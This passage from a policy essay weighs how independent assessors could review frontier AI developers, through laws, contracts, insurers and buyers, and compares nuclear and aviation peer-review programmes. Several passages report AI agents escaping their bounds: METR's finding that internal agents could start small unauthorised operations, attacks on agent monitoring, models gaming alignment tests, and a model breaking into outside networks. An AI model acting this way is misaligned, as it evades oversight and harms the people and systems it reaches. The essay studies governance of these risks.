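Supporters of licensed verifiers want to avoid writing test methods into law. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act because it can adapt as models and best practices change. The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), published by Lori Trahan's office about the June draft, argues that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator. Fathom adds that verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and that the government could revoke the licence of one whose work proved inadequate.

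Scholl thinks assessors would compete on speed and cost, as the credit-rating agencies did. In many markets, customers push back against careless checks because they don't want to buy something unsafe, such as a building that could easily burn down. But most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people other than the buyer, so some buyers might take minimal oversight as a sign that a company concentrates on useful features. The penalties for careless checking can also be trivial. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of $745,000.

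The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers some reason to report weaknesses in writing. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair. Payment for the annual audits also couldn't depend on the result.

The threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if the government checks verifiers' work often enough. Suppose a lenient verifier earns $20 million from Northmoor that a strict one would lose, and its licence is worth $100 million in future income. Leniency is profitable if the chance of losing the licence is below 20 percent. If every repeat assessment exposed a lenient verifier, the government would have to repeat more than one in five assessments to make leniency unprofitable. With less checking, the leniency might be discovered only through a disaster.

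The bill would also weaken the deterrent of lawsuits. Licensed verifiers would be immune from suits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The argument for immunity is that few organisations would take the job if a single mistake could ruin them. ARI accepts limited protection while government examiners check the same risks, but not once the public depends on the verifiers. It considers a robust market of verifiers "that enjoys immunity from its own negligent conduct" about the worst possible outcome.

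The immunity also doesn't deal with the lawsuit assessors are most likely to face. It covers losses from catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't obviously help a verifier if Northmoor sued them for defamation or revealing a trade secret.

ARI's safeguards address Scholl's concern more fully. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer, and verifiers would rotate. The government would do all the examinations at first. In the last of three phases, each developer would choose one verifier for each area of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would trigger a review, so Northmoor would gain little by picking a lenient verifier.

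This plan's weakness is that it relies on the government to hire and keep the right people. ARI expects the volume of examinations to be the problem rather than competence, and would have the government keep a share of them permanently so that it doesn't lose the skill. With only about five frontier developers, that seems feasible. On balance, Scholl is right about a market in which developers choose and pay their verifiers, as they would under the July bill. His objection is much weaker when someone else assigns one of the two verifiers.

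### The developers' own proposals

OpenAI's proposal would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also undergo annual audits, and those above certain capability thresholds would undergo periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI certifies.

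In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) points out that the evaluation would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI has the staff to finish it on time. An underfunded agency would miss deadlines, and every missed deadline would free a developer to go ahead. Khan adds that the annual audit wouldn't test whether the company's public report is complete or its redactions fair. OpenAI argues that a new institution should build expertise before taking on more authority, and that developers would have to publish the findings and their responses. That is a fair argument about the first few years, but it doesn't justify the deadline rule, because waiting a few more weeks would hurt a developer much less than the release of an untested, dangerous model would hurt the public.

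The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, is a little stricter. Developers would give the National Security Agency pre-release access for 30 days, extendable by 30 more, and would generally have to follow its recommendations. But MeriTalk reports that they could also go ahead if the government didn't finish in time.

Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's. Khan describes it as a testing regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails. This would supply the binding order that OpenAI leaves out. The obvious fear is that an administration would use such a power against companies it dislikes. Two days after Anthropic made its proposal, the government did halt one of its models, through the export directive. That episode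 can support either side, but I think—

 a published test with a right of appeal would leave less room for abuse than a directive with neither.

Anthropic's proposal would complement a review of practices and could make it more effective, because a company that needs permission to release a model has a strong reason to cooperate with assessors.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favours a standards body funded by the industry. It could write criteria, hire assessors and publish results, and its membership rules could require access and corrections. But the companies paying for it could weaken its scrutiny of them, and if it punished members without legal backing, it would resemble the dress designers' guild whose boycott the US Supreme Court found illegal in 1941.

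Industry funding is much less of a problem for a review body when companies can't leave it and a government agency supervises it. American brokers, for example, fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which inspects and fines them. Federal law makes most brokers join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the authority's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

### A minimum set of powers

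Eight powers would cover the tasks in the first table, so a legislature could make joint reviews work without adopting any of these proposals in full.

1. **Access, with a daily fine for refusal.** Assessors could demand documents, models and interviews, and the company would have to preserve its records during the review. The fine should grow with revenue. This would reach developers that never volunteer, and a company that opened its files would no longer look worse than one that kept them shut.
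2. **Access to computing records held by others.** Cloud providers and subsidiaries would have to show how much computing a developer used and when. Assessors could then look for training runs missing from the company's own list.
3. **Appointment of at least one assessor by someone else.** A regulator or an independent fund would choose, and the developer could object only on stated grounds. This would take away most of the benefit of shopping for a lenient reviewer.
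4. **Protection for staff who talk to assessors.** It should cover former employees and contractors, and override confidentiality agreements for safety matters. Assessors would hear about decisions that nobody wrote down.
5. **Permission to share findings.** Assessors at different developers could warn each other of a common weakness, and developers could agree on criteria, without antitrust liability. The exemption should exclude prices, hiring and release dates. It would let a flaw found at Northmoor lead to a check at its rivals the same week.
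6. **A limited shield from lawsuits.** A developer couldn't sue over findings made in good faith. Victims could still sue an assessor for gross negligence, up to the amount of insurance that the law requires it to carry. Small organisations could then afford to take part without becoming careless.
7. **A right to publish, with a referee for redactions.** The assessors would issue the report themselves, and an official who can read the full text would settle disputes within 30 days. Readers would no longer have to choose between the company's word and the assessors'.
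8. **Orders to correct a serious weakness before it becomes an emergency.** A regulator would issue the order after hearing the developer, which could appeal to a court. Northmoor could no longer answer a recommendation by promising to do nothing.

The fourth power would be the easiest to pass, since California has already written most of the text. The first would matter most, because the other seven are of little use at a company that won't let reviewers in. The eighth will probably meet the most resistance, and a legislature that can't agree on it could start by requiring developers to publish their reasons whenever they reject a recommendation.

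## Whether joint reviews can work without a statute

Four frontier developers have accepted something close to a joint assessment, although no law required it. In February and March 2026, METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in a single exercise. METR was the only assessor and didn't rate the companies against a published standard. The exercise is therefore better evidence about whether rivals will give the same outsider access than about the later steps of a joint assessment.

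### What the four companies accepted

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used agents and how the company monitored them. Companies also privately reported incidents in which agents had misbehaved. Some of the evidence consisted only of the companies' statements, such as that they hadn't deliberately trained the models' written reasoning to look readable. Besides the private reports for each company, METR published a report on all four that runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped it negotiate the agreements. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or defend it against a determined shutdown.

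The companies had no approval rights over the public report, though each could redact the appendices about itself. Each could also leave silently, with no public record that it had ever taken part, as *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* points out. (That commentary urges Congress to make such reviews compulsory.)

Because companies can leave silently, outsiders can't tell why one is missing from a published report, even when the reason is innocent. METR lists Amazon alongside the four companies in the public report as having worked with it to pilot frontier risk assessments, but the report doesn't cover Amazon. Amazon may have taken part in a different pilot, and its absence isn't evidence of a bad result.

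The depth of access varied too. METR describes embedding a researcher at only one company, Anthropic, to attack its monitoring of agents. That researcher called one weakness "a pretty severe vulnerability". There was no comparable finding at the other three companies, perhaps only because nobody had looked as hard.

Taking part also required little of the companies, which contributed staff time and access while METR's donors funded the work. They agreed before anyone had seen a report of this kind. METR had planned since November 2025 to repeat such reviews periodically. A second round would be a harder test of voluntary participation, because the companies now know what METR is willing to publish.

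### Why a developer might join or refuse

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can read that material and report their conclusions. This gives any developer a good reason to want a review, since people would give less weight to the company's own assurance.

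Investors and customers may also want that assurance. ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when it let METR study its research data, although co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work began because the company expected progress to keep accelerating. A bank that uses a coding agent on its systems can't check how the developer monitors its models, but it can ask to see an assessor's report.

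Staff can pressure a developer too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that a number of researchers and leaders in the industry now consider loss of control urgent enough to justify slowing down. Employees who believe this are hard to replace, and some may leave a company that keeps assessors out.

Fear of regulation probably matters more than any of these. The Next Web argues that companies give the US government early access to models because they prefer it to legislation. They can abandon these access agreements at any time. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed creating a standards body of the kind Demis Hassabis favours. Those talks began before the alarm in September.

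But the threat of legislation has to be believable, because a company that expects Congress to do nothing has less to gain by volunteering. NPR read the White House accord as a sign that no regulation was coming for now. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that a Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September ended without agreement on what to do.

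Liability can push a developer toward joint reviews or away from them. On 29 September a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The group asked for a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages, and OpenAI called the suit meritless (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Future plaintiffs may seek damages. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told a panel that a negligence claim generally requires a failure to take reasonable precautions (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

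Suppose assessors warn Northmoor in March that a test machine can reach the internet, and in June a model breaks into a hospital's network. If Northmoor had ignored the warning and the model used that connection, the hospital's lawyers would want the March report as evidence. If Northmoor had closed the connection within two days and the model got out another way, the report would help Northmoor's defence. A developer that expects not to act on warnings therefore has a reason to avoid receiving them.

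The fear of leaks is harder to dismiss than the fear of embarrassment. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV, that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Assessors may miss a danger if they can't see that information, but giving them access could let something valuable reach a rival.

### A model with five developers

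Suppose five developers have safety practices of quality 1 to 5, and each knows its own. A review shows outsiders a developer's true quality, but it takes staff time and risks leaks, which the developer counts as a loss of 0.6 points. Outsiders don't know the quality of each developer that declines, so they assume it is the average for all those that decline. Each developer decides whether to take part by comparing that average with its own quality minus 0.6.

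| Developers still outside | Their average | Best of them | What it gets by joining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.4 | Joins |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.4 | Joins |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | Joins |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.4 | Stays out |

Developer 1 would get 0.4 by joining, so it stays out too. At the start, developer 3 would have got 2.4 by joining and 3 by staying out. It joins only because developers 5 and 4 joined first, which made absence look worse.

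When developers 1 to k are still outside, their average is (k + 1)/2, so developer k, the best of them, gains k − (k + 1)/2 = (k − 1)/2 by revealing itself, before costs. The gain is 2 for developer 5, 1.5 for developer 4, 1 for developer 3 and 0.5 for developer 2. Any cost between 0.5 and 1 therefore gives the same result as 0.6, with developers 5, 4 and 3 joining. If hostile headlines about the findings raise everyone's cost from 0.6 to 1.6, only developer 5 joins.

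A discount from insurers worth 0.2 would lower the cost to 0.4 and persuade developer 2 to join. Developer 1 would then be the only developer not taking part, and outsiders would correctly rate it 1. A review would only confirm that rating, so developer 1 would join only if the reward exceeded the full cost of the review.

Now suppose companies can withdraw in secret and the assessors don't disclose whom they invited. Outsiders can't tell whether a missing developer refused, left after an alarming first meeting, or was never invited. If they therefore keep assuming that every missing developer scores the original average of 3, developers 5 and 4 still join, but developer 3 does better by staying out or withdrawing early. Participation falls from three companies to two, and the published results average 4.5, although the industry's true average is 3.

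A more suspicious public would start to rate absent companies lower, and the result would move back towards the first one. Letting companies leave secretly also has a benefit that the model leaves out. Real companies don't know exactly how good their practices are, and some will try a review only if they can leave without a scandal. Secret exits may have been necessary to get four rivals into METR's first exercise.

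The model fits what happened in 2026 reasonably well, since METR's four participants are also the four highest-rated companies in the Future of Life Institute's July index. But they are all large American developers that already worked with METR, and the public doesn't know which other companies METR approached, so size and familiarity could explain their participation as easily as quality.

### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

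Other industries have run voluntary safety programmes for decades. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry groups were key to improving safety in nuclear power and aviation, and draws lessons from both for AI.

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes people from other operators visits each plant, watches the staff at work and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare.

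In 1980 the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Plants also went from producing less than 60 percent of their potential output to about 90 percent. INPO wasn't responsible for all of this improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience.

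The regulator also gave INPO's criticism more force. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left. Joseph Rees recounts this in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his history of INPO, and treats the regulator's power as essential support for peer pressure.

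Nuclear operators also have a financial stake in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, all reactor operators have to contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor they own. An operator with a good safety record can therefore have to pay for an accident at someone else's plant. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. Even this insurance isn't purely voluntary, because the regulator requires operators to insure their plants.

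INPO's secrecy helps plant staff speak frankly, but it also keeps the public from checking INPO's work. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's lid, down to a thin steel lining. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught it in time.

### Airlines that pool their accident data

Since 1997, airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies in the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) have studied accidents together, estimated which changes would prevent the most deaths, and agreed to make them. CAST doesn't rate anyone. Its goal was to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80 percent in ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reports that the risk fell 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The FAA attributes the fall to CAST's work together with new aircraft,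 regulations and other activities, and nobody has cleanly separated CAST's share.

CAST depended on a regulator in a different way from INPO. The FAA helps lead the team, and could make a measure compulsory if voluntary adoption was too slow or patchy. The FAA also runs programmes in which airlines and crews can report honest mistakes, usually without punishment, and federal rules protect much of that information from disclosure. An airline can't promise its pilots that the government won't act against them. Shared liability and insurance seem to have mattered much less than for nuclear power, but airlines share a reputation, since a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them.

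Pooling data doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched about three years of existing records and found more than 15,000 close approaches between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

| Condition | Nuclear power | US airlines | Frontier AI |
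|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator can stop an unsafe operator | Yes | Yes | In the EU, for models; in the US, only by improvised means such as export controls |
| One company's accident costs the others | Yes, partly by law | Yes, if passengers stay away | Sometimes, but rivals may gain customers |
| Insurance rewards a good review | Yes | Little sign of it | Little sign of it |
| Reviewers see what the companies compete on | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |
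| People broadly agree how to measure safety | Yes | Yes | For some practices only |
| Most of the industry takes part | All operators | Most large airlines | Four companies in METR's exercise |

AI developers share some of the consequences of each other's accidents. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face led to a Senate hearing about AI agents in general, and any law that follows will bind its rivals too. But if customers leave OpenAI after an accident, Anthropic or Google can sign them up. When INPO began, most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so neighbouring operators couldn't take their customers. They had little to lose by sharing a better maintenance method, whereas an AI developer may want to keep its methods for training or controlling a model to itself.

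Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, doubts that assessors have enough settled science. Companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that outsiders can cleanly verify, and a model may score well on an alignment test because training taught it to game the test. She worries that people who talk of "verifying" and "auditing" overstate what current methods can do. She is right about loss of control, and using INPO's rating scale there would suggest more precision than anyone has. Her objection is much weaker for isolating test machines or protecting model weights, where assessors can count records and test the security controls. A voluntary programme should begin with those practices and publish its evidence on the harder questions without a score.

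American AI developers have only two of the conditions that helped the two older programmes, and both are limited. One developer's failure would harm the others only weakly, and the regulator in Brussels has only recently gained its powers. Much of the pressure on developers would therefore have to come from their agreements with assessors.

### Contract terms that could replace some legal powers

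More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that contains many of the terms a strong contract needs. The signatories ask that evaluators have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, private conversations with employees, direct communication with the board, and protection against retaliatory lawsuits. They also call for several evaluator organisations at each company and a public account of where those organisations' conclusions differ.

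Northmoor could commit to these terms for three years, before anyone knows what its next model will be like. The access should stay fixed throughout, because otherwise Northmoor could renegotiate after each report and narrow the access whenever the assessors came close to something awkward. Northmoor could also instruct its cloud provider to release computing bills to the team, which would partly replace a subpoena. The provider would have to agree, and the team would still see only the accounts Northmoor had disclosed.

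The organisers would name every participant on the day work begins, so that any withdrawal is visible. If Northmoor left, the organisers would announce it within two working days. Companies worried that an early review could go badly could first run a private trial, as long as the public programme had a fixed start date. In the five-developer model, the option of a private trial would bring developer 3 back.

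The terms of these reviews have improved without legislation, and a ban on vetoes is already achievable. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which METR published on 20 October. To its credit, Anthropic didn't use that right, made no redactions and changed none of the conclusions. But because vetoed reviews aren't published, readers can't tell from the published ones how often companies use a veto. For the review that METR published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether important findings depended on the missing information. METR's newer embedded agreement rules out a veto.

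Funding arrangements are less advanced. In September Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there was no settled system for paying independent evaluators. Under the open letter's proposal, assessors could count on funding even after they publish something unflattering. Suppose five developers each paid $30 million upfront into a common fund for three years of work. If Northmoor left after the first year, its remaining $20 million would stay in the fund and the assessors could finish their reports on the others. A court would probably accept this more readily than a penalty for leaving, because the money is an advance payment for a shared service.

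### Pressure from insurers and buyers

Insurers could make a review a condition of cover, much as a fire insurer asks for sprinklers. They would need to know how much a good review reduces losses, but they have almost no loss history for catastrophic AI risks. In late 2025 W. R. Berkley and other insurers were seeking to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to pay for a review of it.

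Discounts may also be too small to matter. If Northmoor pays $40 million a year for insurance and a review costs it $6 million, a 10 percent discount saves it only $4 million, less than the cost of the review. Insurers would create a stronger incentive by refusing to insure Northmoor without a review, but a company that spends tens of billions on computing might go uninsured. The panel that Keith covered discussed mandatory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which would prevent this but would need a statute. Developers could found a mutual insurer by contract, as the nuclear operators did, though the most careless would have the least reason to join at a fair price.

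Buyers have more influence. Suppose ten banks each pay Northmoor $30 million a year, and each decides to buy only from developers that have undergone a joint assessment. Northmoor would then risk losing $300 million a year in revenue if it refused a $6 million review. The banks should decide separately, because an antitrust court could see an agreement among them as a boycott.

Visa, Mastercard and other card companies use contracts to impose a security standard on businesses that handle card payments, which shows that private buyers and networks can spread a standard widely. But passing an assessment does not guarantee security. The retailer Target said it was certified under the card standard in September 2013, and a few months later thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from its systems. Buyers should therefore ask for the assessors' findings and the list of overdue corrections,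 as well as proof that a review took place.

The US government is a very large buyer and could require safety reviews in many of its contracts. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, showing a willingness to blacklist AI companies that refuse government demands. A buyer with that much power could get a reluctant developer to agree to a review. It could also use a review as a pretext in an unrelated dispute, so the requirement should refer to published criteria and apply to every supplier.

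### A developer that refuses

None of these terms binds a company that doesn't sign. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, told Congress in July that voluntary alliances "cannot compel participation", and the objection applies equally to the best-drafted access agreement. A company that does sign may not stay bound. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of the White House accord that companies could stop being "morally bound", and a developer could decline to renew its three-year contract without breaking any promise.

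The developers that do not take part may account for most of the risk. In the five-developer model, suppose the yearly chance of a serious incident is 1 percent at developer 5, 2 percent at developer 4, and so on up to 5 percent at developer 1. The expected number of incidents across the industry is then 0.15 a year. If a review halves the risk at each company that takes part, and only developers 3, 4 and 5 do, the expected number falls to 0.12, a reduction of 20 percent. It would fall by half if developers 1 and 2, which would benefit most from reviews, also took part.

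Publicity has limited effect on a company that is willing to look bad. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, said Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify. Congress can subpoena a witness who refuses, but assessors can only record a refusal and study what the company has published.

Insurers and customers can put pressure on a company that ignores assessors only if it needs their coverage or business. A developer with patient investors could train a dangerous model, use it only for its own research and sell nothing. It would have no customers to ask for a report, so assessors would need a legal right to enter.
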